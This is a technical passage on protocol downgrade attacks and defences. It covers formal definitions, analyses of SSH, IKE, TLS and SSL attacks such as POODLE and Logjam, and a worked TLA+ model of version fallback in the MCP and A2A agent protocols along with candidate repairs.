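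A session *π* counts as downgraded if it has a partner session *π′* and

complete(*π*) ∧ DP(cfg(*π*), cfg(*π′*)) ∧ mode(*π*) ≠ Nego(cfg(*π*), cfg(*π′*)).

Partner sessions have opposite roles and share an identifier, usually the pair of random values that the parties exchange at the start. A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has a negligible chance of producing a downgraded session.

DP, for "downgrade protection", selects the pairs of configurations that the guarantee covers. It must exclude some pairs, because if both parties accept a mode in which everything is broken, including the signatures, no cryptographic check can keep an attacker from forcing them into it. How much DP excludes is therefore a useful way to compare protocols. In SSH, it restricts only the configuration of the party it protects, including which keys that party accepts. TLS 1.2 clients get no such protection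 when the server supports weak groups, however carefully the server's other options were chosen.

The modeller also has to decide what Nego returns. If it returns a set of equally acceptable modes, the SIGMA example becomes downgrade secure, because the attacker can only steer the parties to a group that both accept. If versions were treated the same way, the old version would be as acceptable as the new one, and a proof of downgrade security would not rule out an attacker steering the parties to the old version.

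A separate condition, *negotiation correctness*, requires that a party never ends up in a mode its own configuration rules out. The FREAK attack of 2015 exploited TLS clients that violated this condition. They didn't offer "export-grade" encryption, a deliberately weak kind left over from US export rules, but still accepted export-grade keys when a server sent them.

### Why authentication does not imply it

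In the SIGMA example, A and B agree on the group and both public values. Lowe's agreement properties require the parties to hold the same values, whereas downgrade resilience requires them to use the mode their configurations call for.

Theorems about protocols with several modes typically guarantee authentication only for modes that the analyst has classed as strong. Once an attacker has moved the parties into a weak mode, the theorem no longer applies to their session, so it doesn't rule out the attack.

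Authentication implies downgrade security if every mode a party could end up in is strong and the authentication covers everything that influences the choice of mode. This is little help during a migration, when people keep the old version enabled despite its weaknesses.

Proving downgrade security directly is more useful because it reduces what else needs checking. Bhargavan and colleagues show that, for protected configurations, only the modes the parties would choose without an attacker matter for authentication. Two programs that prefer the new version could then keep a flawed old version enabled for other partners without exposing their own connections to its flaws. The theorem also assumes that the strong modes stay secure while weak modes run alongside them. This assumption can fail when versions share keys, as in the DROWN attack on TLS.

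To keep the proofs manageable, the researchers reduced each protocol to a *sub-protocol* containing only the messages and checks that affect negotiation. They showed that any attacker who can downgrade the full protocol can also downgrade the sub-protocol, so proving the sub-protocol secure against downgrades also proves it for the full protocol. An attack on the sub-protocol has to be tried against the full protocol, which may include a check that stops it. The researchers did this work by hand but considered ProVerif and Tamarin well suited to searching sub-protocols for attacks.

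### Results for SSH, IKE, ZRTP and TLS

| Protocol | Main use | Gap in authenticating the negotiation | Downgrade secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH 2 | Remote login | None: both parties sign both lists of algorithms | Yes, if both authenticate with public keys |
| IKEv1 | Setting up IPsec connections | The responder's choice | No |
| IKEv2 | Setting up IPsec connections | The responder doesn't sign the initiator's offer | No |
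| ZRTP | Encrypted voice calls | Protocol versions and some options | No |
| TLS 1.0 to 1.2 | Web connections | The server's signature omits most of the negotiated options | Only if all the options are strong |

The SSH proof assumes only secure signatures, secure hash functions and keys the attacker doesn't control, so it holds even if the key exchange is weak. It doesn't cover the choice of login method, so an attacker might still make a client use a password instead of a public key if the server allows both.

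In IKEv1, the parties authenticate the list of proposals but not the one the responder picked, so an attacker can replace the choice with a weaker proposal from the same list. Adding the choice and both identities to the authenticated data fixes this. In IKEv2, the responder signs its choice but not the list it received, so an attacker can delete the strong proposals. To complete the attack, the attacker must also break a weak option that the initiator still accepts, such as a 768-bit group. Having the responder sign the initiator's first message would stop the attack, but the responder would lose *deniability*, the ability to deny later that it took part in that conversation.

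IKE has no way to negotiate between its two versions. An initiator tries IKEv2 and falls back to IKEv1 if that fails. The IKEv2 specification states that an attacker can trick two programs that support IKEv2 into using IKEv1, and recommends logging the fallback.

In ZRTP, callers detect an attacker by comparing short strings that each derives from the session key. The derivation omits the protocol version, so an attacker can change the version without making the strings differ.

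### From SSL 3.0 back to SSL 2.0

In SSL 2.0, a predecessor of TLS, an attacker could edit the client's list of algorithms without either side noticing. SSL 3.0 fixed this by having each party send a `Finished` message containing a *message authentication code* (MAC) of the handshake so far. A MAC is a checksum made with a secret key. But many servers still accepted SSL 2.0, so an attacker could avoid the new check by getting the parties to use the older version.

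SSL 3.0's designers expected attackers to downgrade connections to SSL 2.0. Paul Kocher proposed that a client supporting SSL 3.0 put a fixed pattern in the padding of the secret it encrypts with the server's RSA key. A server that supports SSL 3.0 detects interference if it finds this pattern in an SSL 2.0 connection, while an older server ignores the pattern.

The defence assumes that SSL 2.0 connections always use RSA encryption. Wagner and Schneier (1996), in *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 Protocol*, found that the SSL 3.0 specification allowed servers to break this assumption, because it let them accept the newer version's algorithms in an SSL 2.0 opening message:

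```
client   -> attacker : version 3.0, RSA
attacker -> server   : version 2.0, Diffie-Hellman
server   -> client   : version 2.0, Diffie-Hellman
server   -> client   : signed public value
client   -> server   : public value
```

The client never encrypts anything with RSA, so it has nowhere to put the pattern. The version number and algorithm list in the opening message are unauthenticated, and the SSL 2.0 handshake does not confirm what the client originally offered.

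Wagner and Schneier found a second gap in session resumption, which lets a client reconnect using a secret from an earlier connection. The specification did not stop a server from resuming an SSL 3.0 session under SSL 2.0. An attacker could resume a victim's session this way, select export-grade encryption, try all the 40-bit keys and then send data as the victim. They recommended that servers refuse to change versions on resumption and drop non-RSA methods from SSL 2.0 connections. In the long term, they wanted servers to stop accepting SSL 2.0.

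Kocher's check also failed in OpenSSL, where an off-by-one error kept the library from ever detecting the special padding, according to a change note from 2000 in a copy of the code hosted by the standards body ETSI. Ordinary connections still worked, so only a test that simulated a rollback would have revealed the error.

### The browser retries behind POODLE

By 2014, TLS had authenticated version negotiation, and browsers were undermining it for the sake of compatibility. Some servers failed when they received an offer of a version they didn't know, instead of replying with an older one. Browsers worked around this by trying again with a lower version, as Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, explain. An attacker could trigger the retries by blocking connections:

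```
browser -> attacker : offer TLS 1.2    (blocked)
browser -> attacker : offer TLS 1.1    (blocked)
browser -> attacker : offer TLS 1.0    (blocked)
browser -> server   : offer SSL 3.0
server  -> browser  : accept SSL 3.0
```

The attacker doesn't alter any message in the final handshake, so that handshake's `Finished` messages are correct. However, nothing authenticates the failures of the earlier attempts. The browser can't tell whether an old server or an attacker caused those failures, and the server can't check whether the browser could have offered a higher version.

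A modeller can also miss this downgrade by taking the browser's configuration from its last offer, because Nego then returns SSL 3.0 and the outcome appears correct. To detect it, the modeller has to include every version the browser supports in the configuration and treat the attempts as parts of one negotiation.

Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014) reported that nearly all browsers still supported SSL 3.0, which was nearly 18 years old. The protocol was weak because its MAC didn't cover the padding at the end of an encrypted message. An attacker who could run a script in the victim's browser could make it send many requests containing a login cookie, then replace the padding in each with an encrypted block containing part of the cookie. The server accepted one altered request in 256 on average, and each acceptance revealed one byte, so recovering a 16-byte cookie would take about 4,000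 requests.

### Logjam

The Logjam attack of May 2015 used an option left over from an earlier period, Diffie-Hellman with export-grade groups of only 512 bits (Bhargavan, *Protecting TLS from Legacy Crypto*). It did not need a version change or a retry. In TLS, a *cipher suite* is a named combination of algorithms. Below, `DHE` stands for ordinary Diffie-Hellman suites and `DHE-EXPORT` for the weak ones.

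```
client   -> attacker : offer DHE
attacker -> server   : offer DHE-EXPORT
server   -> attacker : choose DHE-EXPORT
attacker -> client   : choose DHE
server   -> client   : 512-bit group and public value, signed
client   -> attacker : public value; Finished
attacker -> client   : forged Finished
```

The client doesn't support `DHE-EXPORT`, and to the client, the server appears to have chosen ordinary Diffie-Hellman with an unusually small group. The server's signature is valid because it covers the random values, the group and the server's public value, but not the cipher suite, which the attacker changed. Enforcing a minimum group size would also have stopped the attack, but many clients didn't do so.

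The `Finished` messages cover the cipher suite, but the parties derive the MAC keys from the exchange the attacker has just broken, so the attacker can compute the keys and forge a `Finished` message that matches what the client saw. According to Bhargavan and colleagues, about a quarter of web servers still supported export-grade suites when researchers checked, although these had been deprecated in 2000.

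### Authenticating the whole negotiation

The most general defence is for each party to authenticate everything that influenced the choice, including the options that weren't chosen. How well this works depends on the key. A MAC made with a newly negotiated key is only as strong as the weakest key exchange the parties accept. A signature with a long-term key avoids this, provided that the signature and hash algorithms are strong and the attacker doesn't have the key. SSH and TLS 1.3 both use signatures this way.

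The signature has to cover earlier attempts as well. In draft 10 of TLS 1.3, a server could ask the client to try again with a different group, and both parties then restarted the hash that the server would sign. The signature therefore did not cover the client's first offer, which allowed some downgrades of the group. Continuing the hash across the retry fixed this.

Even a complete signature in the new version can't stop an attacker from moving the parties to an old version, where the server follows the old rules about what to sign. The remaining defences address this by changing how new software behaves when it uses an old version.

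### Signalling a retry

Moeller and Langley (2015) addressed the browser retries in the standard RFC 7507, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*. A client that retries with a lower version adds a special value to its list of cipher suites. Old servers ignore the value because they don't recognize it. An updated server rejects the connection if it supports a higher version than the one offered.

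In the POODLE sequence, the browser's SSL 3.0 offer would carry the signal, and an updated server that supports TLS would refuse the offer. The defence assumes that both sides have adopted it and that the attacker can't delete the signal. The second assumption holds only if the old version's handshake authenticates the list of cipher suites, which carries the signal. An attacker who can forge `Finished` messages, as in Logjam, can remove the signal and hide the change.

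The standard only recommends that clients send the signal. Moeller and Langley allow a client to omit it while a new version is being introduced, when a smooth fallback may be preferable to a failed connection. In a model that includes such a client, the downgrade is possible again.

Operators also need to update servers in the right order. Suppose a website runs on several machines, some of which fail when a client offers TLS 1.2. A client that reaches one of these retries with TLS 1.1 and the signal. If the retry reaches an updated machine that supports TLS 1.2, that machine rejects it, and an honest user can't connect. Moeller and Langley recommend first updating every machine with the new protocol version switched off, and enabling it only when no old machines remain.

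### A marker in the server's random value

TLS 1.3 has a defence against downgrade attacks that works even when the server selects an older version. In the form that Bhargavan and colleagues analysed, the server includes its highest supported version in the random value it sends at the start of every handshake. A client that supports TLS 1.3 but is offered TLS 1.2 checks this value and stops the handshake if the value shows that the server also supports TLS 1.3.

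The random value is a good place for the marker because older versions already protect it. In TLS 1.2 with Diffie-Hellman, the server's signature omits the cipher suite but covers the random values, so an attacker can't change the marker without forging a signature. Old clients treat the marker as random data, so servers can add it without breaking compatibility.

In the proof, an attacker can succeed only through a repeated random value, a hash collision or a forged signature. With *n* sessions and 192 random bits left in the server's value, the probability of a repeat is at most about *n*²/2¹⁹³. This is around 2⁻¹¹³ even after a trillion sessions, so in practice the defence depends on the hash and the signature. Both must be strong in every version the client accepts, because an attacker can choose the version in which to attempt a forgery.

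The proof covers only Diffie-Hellman connections, because the server doesn't sign its random value in the older RSA key exchange. It shows protection only for clients, and it requires that servers not use the same RSA key for both signing and encryption. The defence doesn't protect a client whose server supports TLS 1.3 but omits the marker, since the client can't distinguish that server from an old one.

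An earlier attempt to hide a version marker in existing data created a new weakness. In TLS connections that used RSA encryption, the client put its highest version inside the encrypted secret, and the server compared it with the version in the opening message. In 2003, Vlastimil Klíma and colleagues showed that many servers revealed whether the two matched, which helped attackers decrypt secrets. A downgrade check therefore needs its own security analysis, including how the server behaves when the check fails.

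### Removing the old version

An attacker can't force two parties to use an old version if either one refuses it. This defence requires no cooperation from the other side and no assumptions about cryptography, but it cuts off everyone who still needs the old version. The refusing party also has to reject the old version whenever it appears, because leaving it out of the opening offer isn't enough, as the FREAK clients showed.

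The IETF's *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (RFC 8996, 2021) formally deprecated both versions. In a draft of that document, *Deprecating TLSv1.0 and TLSv1.1*, Moriarty and Farrell (2021) state that the update prohibits falling back to them. RFC 8996 also made RFC 7507 obsolete, which had been published six years earlier.

### TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3 in one model

Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi, in *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate* (2017), checked whether draft 18 of TLS 1.3 stayed secure alongside TLS 1.2. They built a ProVerif model in which every client and server supports both versions, the kind of model labelled *M*<sub>dual</sub> at the start.

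To let ProVerif find attacks on weak cryptography, the researchers modeled a strong and a weak form of each algorithm. Every calculation in a weak Diffie-Hellman group gives the same result, so the attacker always knows the secret. A weak hash function gives every message the same hash. With weak encryption, the attacker can have any message decrypted. The weak forms are weaker than the real algorithms, so a proof that holds with them should also hold if known attacks improve.

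They began with TLS 1.2 alone and used ProVerif to check whether an attacker could learn a message. It found a counterexample in which the attacker had the server's private key. They added this case to the property as an exception and ran ProVerif again, repeating this until the proof succeeded. The final property had five exceptions. Removing any of them brought back an attack, so each is a real condition on how people configure TLS 1.2.

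They then combined the models and asked about sessions in which the server had chosen TLS 1.3.

| Exception in TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.2 sessions affected | Effect on TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or compromised server key | All that use the key | Also breaks TLS 1.3 sessions that rely on the key |
| Weak Diffie-Hellman group | The session that uses it | Allows a downgrade to TLS 1.2 if the marker is missing |
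| Weak encryption | The session that uses it | None found |
| Weak RSA decryption | All with the same server key | Attacker can forge the server's TLS 1.3 signatures |
| Weak hash in signatures | All with the same server key | Attacker can forge TLS 1.3 signatures |

The last two rows surprised Bhargavan and colleagues, because TLS 1.3 had removed both RSA encryption and weak hashes. Supporting them in TLS 1.2 was still enough to break sessions that used only TLS 1.3. An operator therefore has to disable both in TLS 1.2 to get the guarantees of TLS 1.3.

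With these two weaknesses disabled, ProVerif proved all the properties the researchers expected of the main TLS 1.3 handshake. Messages stayed secret even if an attacker obtained the long-term keys after the session. Each message a server accepted from an authenticated client matched exactly one message the client had sent. The guarantee for clients was slightly weaker because a server may start sending data before it has received the client's certificate. A client could then take data meant for an anonymous visitor as a reply to its authenticated request.

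A further query asked whether an attacker could force two programs that support TLS 1.3 to use TLS 1.2. ProVerif found an attack when both accepted weak Diffie-Hellman groups in TLS 1.2, and the attack disappeared once the researchers added the marker. (They date this countermeasure to draft 13, whereas the 2016 study places it in draft 11.)

The TLS 1.2 model took about 200 lines, plus 400 for the attacker and the weak algorithms and 50 for the properties. Most of the effort went into finding the right properties. ProVerif verified each version alone in a few seconds and the two main handshakes together in several minutes, but a model with every mode of both versions took hours on a powerful workstation. Combining versions therefore increases verification time much faster than it increases the number of lines.

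The model leaves out how software parses messages, so it can't reveal attacks that exploit ambiguous formats. The researchers also used another tool, CryptoVerif, to prove draft 18 secure under more realistic assumptions about cryptography. They left TLS 1.2 and downgrade attacks out of that proof to keep it manageable, so only the symbolic model supports their results about the two versions together.

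## A worked check of version fallback in MCP and A2A

TLS 1.3 protects the choice of version with a signature from the server's long-term key, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't sign its messages. An MCP client that supports both legacy and modern versions works out which the server uses from the kind of error it returns. A model small enough to check by hand shows when this method fails. The model is an original illustration, not a published result, and covers only the choice between legacy and modern, which MCP's documentation calls the server's *era*.

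### How an MCP client chooses a version

According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility*, every request in modern MCP includes its version in the `_meta` field, and the server accepts or rejects each request independently, without a negotiation handshake. Over HTTP the version also appears in a header, and the server must reject the request if the two versions differ. A server that doesn't implement the requested version must return `UnsupportedProtocolVersionError` (code -32022) with a list of the versions it supports. The client should then retry with a version from the list, or report an error if it supports none of them. A client can also request the list in advance by calling `server/discover`, which every modern server must implement.

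Legacy servers predate these rules, so a dual-era client has to recognize them by how they fail. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) explains that, over HTTP, the client may try a modern request first. If the server answers with a 400 error, the client should read the body. If the body contains a recognized modern error, the server is modern, and the client corrects its request or picks another version. If the body is empty or unrecognized, the client falls back to the old `initialize` handshake.

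Local servers usually communicate over *stdio*, where the client starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages through its standard input and output. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client should send `server/discover` before anything else. A normal result or a recognized modern error means the server is modern. Any other error, or no answer within a reasonable time, means the server is legacy.

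The stdio rule was narrower in a May 2026 Model Context Protocol draft, where the client fell back only on error code -32601, "method not found". The final text forbids tying the fallback to a single code, because legacy servers return different errors or none. A GitHub pull request describes tests of the C# SDK that support this decision, in which one Python server answered the probe with -32601 and another with -32600. The wider rule lets clients reach more old servers, but more accidental failures can also be mistaken for an old server.

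The transport page describes the fallback for an HTTP 400 error, but the compatibility table allows it for any error from 400 to 499. Under the table's rule, a 401 that only means the user must log in could make a client treat a modern server as legacy.

That table is meant to summarize every combination of client and server, but it covers only seven of the nine. The compact form below adds the two missing entries in italics. Both follow from the other rules.

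| | Legacy server | Modern server | Dual-era server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legacy client** | Legacy | Fails | Legacy |
| **Dual-era client** | Legacy, after fallback | Modern | *Modern* |
| **Modern client** | Fails | Modern | *Modern* |

Two parties that both support the modern version can end up using a legacy one only if both also accept legacy, which requires that a dual-era client connects to a dual-era server. This combination is one of the two missing entries.

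### A model with 18 configurations

In the TLA+ model below, a client has one of three settings. A `legacy` client always opens with the old handshake, an `auto` client probes and may fall back, and a `pinned` client probes and accepts only the modern version. The server is legacy, modern or dual-era. A relay between them either forwards replies as they are or may replace a modern reply with an error the client doesn't recognize. Every step leaves `client`, `server` and `relay` unchanged.

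```
Handshake == IF server = "modern" THEN "failed" ELSE "legacy"

Init   == /\ client \in {"legacy", "auto", "pinned"}
          /\ server \in {"legacy", "modern", "dual"}
          /\ relay \in {"honest", "altering"}
          /\ reply = "none" /\ era = "none"
Open   == /\ client = "legacy" /\ era = "none"
          /\ era' = Handshake /\ reply' = reply
Probe  == /\ client # "legacy" /\ reply = "none"
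          /\ reply' = IF server = "legacy" THEN "unknown" ELSE "modern"
          /\ era' = era
Alter  == /\ relay = "altering" /\ reply = "modern" /\ era = "none"
          /\ reply' = "unknown" /\ era' = era
Accept == /\ reply = "modern" /\ era = "none"
          /\ era' = "modern" /\ reply' = reply
Reject == /\ reply = "unknown" /\ era = "none"
          /\ era' = IF client = "auto" THEN Handshake ELSE "failed"
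          /\ reply' = reply

NoDowngrade == (client # "legacy" /\ server # "legacy") => era # "legacy"
```

Three client settings, three kinds of server and two kinds of relay give 18 configurations, with 56 reachable states in total. The condition in `NoDowngrade` applies to eight of the configurations, so the invariant isn't vacuous. It holds in seven of them and fails in the eighth, which combines an `auto` client, a dual-era server and an altering relay.

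The result depends on what "supports the modern version" means. `NoDowngrade` treats a client set to `legacy` as not supporting it, even if the client's library does. If the invariant counted the library's support instead, it would also fail whenever a `legacy` client connected to a dual-era server, with or without an altering relay. Three configurations would then fail instead of one.

### One unrecognized error

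The counterexample is `Probe`, `Alter`, `Reject`. Over HTTP it looks like this:

```
client -> relay  : server/discover, version 2026-07-28
relay  -> client : 400 error with an empty body
client -> relay  : initialize, version 2025-11-25
relay  -> server : initialize, version 2025-11-25
server -> client : initialize result, version 2025-11-25
```

The attacker leaves the final handshake untouched, as in the browser retries that POODLE exploited, so the client and server each look like an ordinary legacy peer to the other.

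If a client skips `server/discover` and opens with a real tool call, the relay can also forward the call, let the server carry it out and replace only the reply. The client then falls back and may resend the call in the legacy format, so a refund could be paid twice. Probing with a request that has no side effects avoids this.

The relay could also edit the list of supported versions in a recognized error. The specification's sample error lists 2026-07-28 and 2025-11-25. If the relay deletes 2026-07-28, only 2025-11-25 remains, and that version begins with `initialize`. The stdio rules require the client to use a listed version but also forbid it from falling back to `initialize`, and here it cannot do both. A careful modeller would include both readings, one in which the client refuses to fall back and reports an error, and one in which it uses the listed version, which gives the relay a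 second way to force a downgrade.

### Encryption, gateways and wrappers

If the client has an encrypted connection to the real server and checks the server's certificate, nobody in between can replace a reply. That rules out the altering relay, and `NoDowngrade` holds in the remaining nine configurations.

An attacker can still cut an encrypted connection, but whether this helps the attacker depends on how the client interprets the failure. Bitcoin's newer transport encrypts traffic between nodes, but its designers encouraged software to retry with the old, unencrypted transport after an immediate disconnection. *Security Analysis of Bitcoin's V2 Transport Protocol* (2026) shows that an attacker can force nodes to use the old transport by injecting a packet that resets the connection.

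MCP's TypeScript SDK avoids this in most cases. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, an HTTP timeout, a server error (500 or above) or a login error (401 or 403) makes the connection fail instead of triggering the fallback. In web browsers, however, the SDK falls back if the browser appears to have blocked the probe under its rules for requests to other sites. Browsers give scripts the same kind of error for such a block as for a dropped connection, so an attacker who can only cut connections might be able to trigger the fallback, which would be worth testing.

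Many deployments also have no single encrypted connection between client and server. A gateway that combines several MCP servers behind one address decrypts each request and sends a new one, so it can replace any reply. Even a gateway that isn't malicious can cause a fallback. Model Context Protocol requires intermediaries that reject a request's headers to return a suitable HTTP error, but doesn't require them to include a modern error body. If a gateway answers a client's first request with a bare 400, the client will treat the server as legacy. In a model, this would be an environment step with the same effect as `Alter`.

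On stdio, which has no network to attack, a wrapper can take the relay's place. Developers use wrappers to start a server and log or filter its messages. A wrapper that doesn't support `server/discover` may return "method not found", which makes the client fall back. A modern server that takes too long to start also causes fallback, because on stdio the client treats a timeout as evidence of a legacy server.

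### A verdict that outlives an upgrade

The specification treats the era as a property of the server, not of a request. Because probing takes a round trip, clients should cache the era for as long as the server process runs or, over HTTP, for the server's address. They may also keep it across restarts, and they probe again only if the cached era later fails.

To include the cache, the model needs a variable `cache`, which starts at "none". `Reject` sets it to "legacy" for an `auto` client, `Probe` runs only while it is "none", and there are two new steps:

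```
Upgrade == /\ server = "legacy" /\ era # "none"
           /\ server' = "dual" /\ era' = "none" /\ reply' = "none"
           /\ cache' = cache
Reopen  == /\ cache = "legacy" /\ era = "none"
           /\ era' = Handshake /\ reply' = reply /\ cache' = cache
```

`Upgrade` closes the connection by resetting `era`. Otherwise, a connection open during the upgrade would immediately break the invariant, which is a less interesting failure.

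With an honest relay, `NoDowngrade` now fails after `Probe`, `Reject`, `Upgrade`, `Reopen`. The client correctly learns that the server is legacy, the operator upgrades the server, and the client reconnects with the old handshake. Model Context Protocol's *Gateways and worker fleets*, a guide for TypeScript developers, warns that a stale legacy verdict "succeeds silently forever" because the upgraded server still answers `initialize`. The client notices a stale modern verdict because the first request fails.

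This is a Spec-Fail, as defined earlier, because the client follows every rule. It re-checks only after a failure, which never occurs with a dual-era server.

The cache also prolongs an attack, because a client stores the verdict from a forged reply as it would the verdict from a genuine reply. An attacker who controls the connection for one probe can keep the client on the legacy version long after losing access. The TypeScript guide describes fleets of short-lived clients that share one stored verdict, so a single forged reply could affect all of them.

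Gradual rollouts can cause the same failure. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, recommends its agentgateway for moving traffic between old and new MCP servers behind one address without changing clients. If the gateway sends 10% of requests to the new server, about 90% of the clients that probe at that point will store "legacy" for the whole address. They may keep using the old handshake after all the traffic has moved.

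### Testing the repairs

| Repair | Effect on a forged reply | Effect on a stale verdict | Cost to availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the client to the modern version | Connection fails | Client never stores a legacy verdict | Can't reach legacy-only servers |
| Expire cached verdicts | Downgrade still works | Ends after the expiry period | One extra probe per period |
| Sign the version list | Downgrade still works | None | Servers must manage keys |
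| Require signed lists from known modern servers | Connection fails | Ends once the client learns of the upgrade | A server rollback locks clients out |
| Refuse legacy traffic at the server | Connection fails | One failed connection, then a new probe | Legacy clients lose access |

Pinning the client to one protocol version removes the only step that leads from an unrecognized error to the old handshake. An attacker can still make the connection fail but can't weaken it. The model follows the TypeScript SDK, where a pinned client probes the server and refuses to continue unless the server offers the pinned version.

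In the Python SDK, a pinned client sends no probe and checks nothing, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*. Some legacy servers accept a tool call without a handshake and process it under the old rules, so a pinned client that calls one would proceed as if the modern version were in use while the server applied the legacy one. The model can't represent this mismatch because it has only one variable for the era. A fuller model would have one for each party and require them to match.

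**Expiring the cache** turns the invariant into a deadline. If an operator upgrades a server at time *u* and verdicts expire after *H*, no client uses the stale verdict to open a connection after *u* + *H*. Connections already open may last longer, since the TypeScript client never changes era once connected. The guide's sample code sets *H* to 24 hours and counts one probe for the first connection, none for the second and one more after the verdict expires. A daily probe adds little overhead over HTTP. On stdio, each probe of a legacy server that ignores unknown requests delays the connection for the full timeout.

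**Signing the version list** seems like the closest match to the TLS defences, but the counterexample still works if that is the only change. The relay can replace the signed list with an unsigned error, which is what a real legacy server would send. To detect this, the client has to know in advance that the server signs its lists, which it could learn from a registry or remember from an earlier connection.

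A proposal for quantum-resistant Wi-Fi has the same limit. The defences in *Post-Quantum Migration of Wi-Fi Key Establishment* (2026) can't protect a device's first connection to a network unless the device already knows that the network supports the new method. The paper's prototype can also fall back to the old method without an attacker, because it announces the new one in only one of two kinds of message.

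A client that records which servers are modern can't distinguish an attack from an operator's rollback to the old software. The Agentic AI Foundation lists immediate rollback among the things operators need during a migration, so this repair would cause failures while operators are already dealing with a problem. The signed list also needs an expiry date, because otherwise an attacker could replay a genuine list from before the upgrade.

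**Refusing legacy traffic** turns a dual-era server into a modern one, and in the model no modern server ends up on the legacy version. It also corrects stale verdicts, because a client whose handshake fails should probe again. In the TypeScript SDK, developers refuse legacy traffic by setting `legacy: 'reject'`. The drawback is that the server rejects every client that still uses the old handshake.

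The Model Context Protocol migration guide allows a compromise in which a server detects legacy requests and sends them to a separate handler. The guide suggests this for servers that still need sessions, but an operator could also use it to limit what legacy clients can do, for example by offering them only tools that read data. An attacker could still force a downgrade, but the client would then lose access to the sensitive tools instead of using them with weaker protection.

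### Different SDKs, different defaults

| SDK | Default client | Client restricted to the modern version |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Old handshake, no probe | Probes, then refuses anything else |
| Python | Probes, then falls back if necessary | Assumes the modern version without probing |
| Ruby | Probes, then falls back if necessary | Skips the old handshake |

The Ruby row follows Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions* and the SDK's other documentation. By default, Python and Ruby clients correspond to `auto` in the model and TypeScript clients to `legacy`. A dual-era server can receive legacy traffic from a TypeScript client and modern traffic from a Python client, although both libraries support both versions. The TypeScript client can't be downgraded in its default configuration, but only because it never tries the modern version.

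The TypeScript SDK's maintainers have practical reasons for their default. With it, upgrading the library doesn't change what existing programs send. Also, some stdio servers, including those built with the official Rust SDK, exit if they receive any request before `initialize`. The TypeScript client therefore sends its probe to a second, short-lived copy of the server, which would slow down a command-line tool that starts a new server for each command.

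The Python documentation says the fallback "only ever fires against a real pre-2026 server". This is true of a direct connection to a server that answers in time, but the model shows why it isn't true in general. The documentation also loosely describes the trigger as a failed probe, so developers should test which HTTP failures cause a fallback.

### The same check for A2A

In A2A 1.0, the agent card lists the agent's interfaces in order of preference, according to Ghumare. Each entry has an address, a message format and a protocol version, and the client takes the first one it can use. The client must send `A2A-Version: 1.0` with every request. If the header is missing, the agent treats the request as version 0.3.

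ADK-Rust's server library, *adk-server 0.8.4*, implements the header rule in a few lines. It treats a missing or empty header as 0.3, selects version 0.3 or 1.0 if the header matches "0.3" or "1.0" exactly, and otherwise returns an error that lists both versions. Clix's *Version Compatibility* describes a running service that also defaults to 0.3.

The default matters most when both versions share an address, as the JSON-RPC interfaces do in the Python SDK's sample card. The server then uses the header to determine which version the client wants, so a proxy that removes unfamiliar headers makes the server apply the default version to every request. This will often cause an error rather than a silent downgrade, because version 1.0 calls `SendMessage` while 0.3 calls `message/send`. An attacker would also have to rewrite the message to complete a downgrade this way.

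Editing the card is easier. If an attacker deletes the 1.0 entries, a client that supports both versions picks a 0.3 entry and sends well-formed 0.3 messages. The model's counterexample also applies here, with the card in place of `reply`, the response to MCP's probe. The same repairs apply, and signatures have the same limitation. A signed card helps only if the client refuses unsigned cards and can detect an old one. For agents that need to serve older clients, Ghumare recommends adding a second entry for 0.3, which also makes the downgrade possible.

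*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes a closely related attack on the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an extension of A2A for purchases. An attacker answers a shopping agent's search for a merchant with an unverified agent card, in which the address identifying the AP2 extension has the digit 1 in place of a letter l. If the shopping agent compares addresses loosely, it connects to the attacker's endpoint, which supports only AP2 0.1. The purchase then lacks the replay protection added in version 0.2. Every later signature check passes because the substitution happens before there is anything to sign. The recommended fix is to require an exact address match and drop the transaction if there isn't one.

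ADK-Rust adds a useful check by including the version it used in each response. A client that asked for 1.0 and sees 0.3 can tell that something changed its request, although the agent may already have acted on it. Other libraries avoid the problem by refusing the old version. For example, the server framework turul-a2a supports only 1.0, so 0.3 clients cannot use it.

MCP has a similar default for missing headers. A server that still supports clients from before June 2025 may treat a request without the version header as 2025-03-26. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway does this, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How AgentCore Gateway supports the MCP 2026-07-28 spec*. Modern requests also include the version in the body, so a server can detect that a proxy has removed the header. The TypeScript SDK follows the safer rule of classing a request as legacy only if the body doesn't specify a modern version.

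### Version declarations in AG-UI and signatures in MCPS

AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to the applications people use to work with them, takes a different approach. In its draft specification, *Versioning and Compatibility*, each side states its protocol version in its opening message. The agent must state its own version rather than repeat the one it received, so the application can detect a downgrade as soon as it happens. A proxy that translates messages must declare the version it sends.

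If MCP servers announced modern support in their replies to `initialize`, a client with an outdated record of a server as legacy could correct it on the next connection. This would fix the failure that occurs without an attacker, with almost no overhead. A relay that alters messages could still delete the announcement, because nothing authenticates it.

AG-UI also requires software to treat a peer of unknown version as current, whereas MCP and A2A assume an old version when information is missing. AG-UI's default works because every addition to the protocol must be safe for older software to ignore. Legacy MCP servers need the handshake, so assuming that an MCP server is modern would often cause the connection to fail.

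An independent proposal, MCPS, adds signatures to MCP. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, an Internet-Draft last revised in August, includes a defence against downgrade attacks called *transcript binding*. After the `initialize` exchange, both parties calculate

hash = SHA-256(client's `initialize` parameters ‖ server's `initialize` result),

where ‖ joins the two texts in a standard format. Each party signs the hash and sends it to the other, and they end the connection if the hashes differ. A relay can then no longer edit the handshake unnoticed.

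The binding doesn't rule out the counterexample in the model, because the relay forges the reply to the earlier probe and leaves the handshake alone. Both parties sign the same hash, and the check passes on a downgraded connection. Draft 10 of TLS 1.3 had a similar gap when a server asked the client to try again. The client could close the gap in MCPS by including the probe and its reply in the hash. The server would then find a probe it never received or a reply it never sent.

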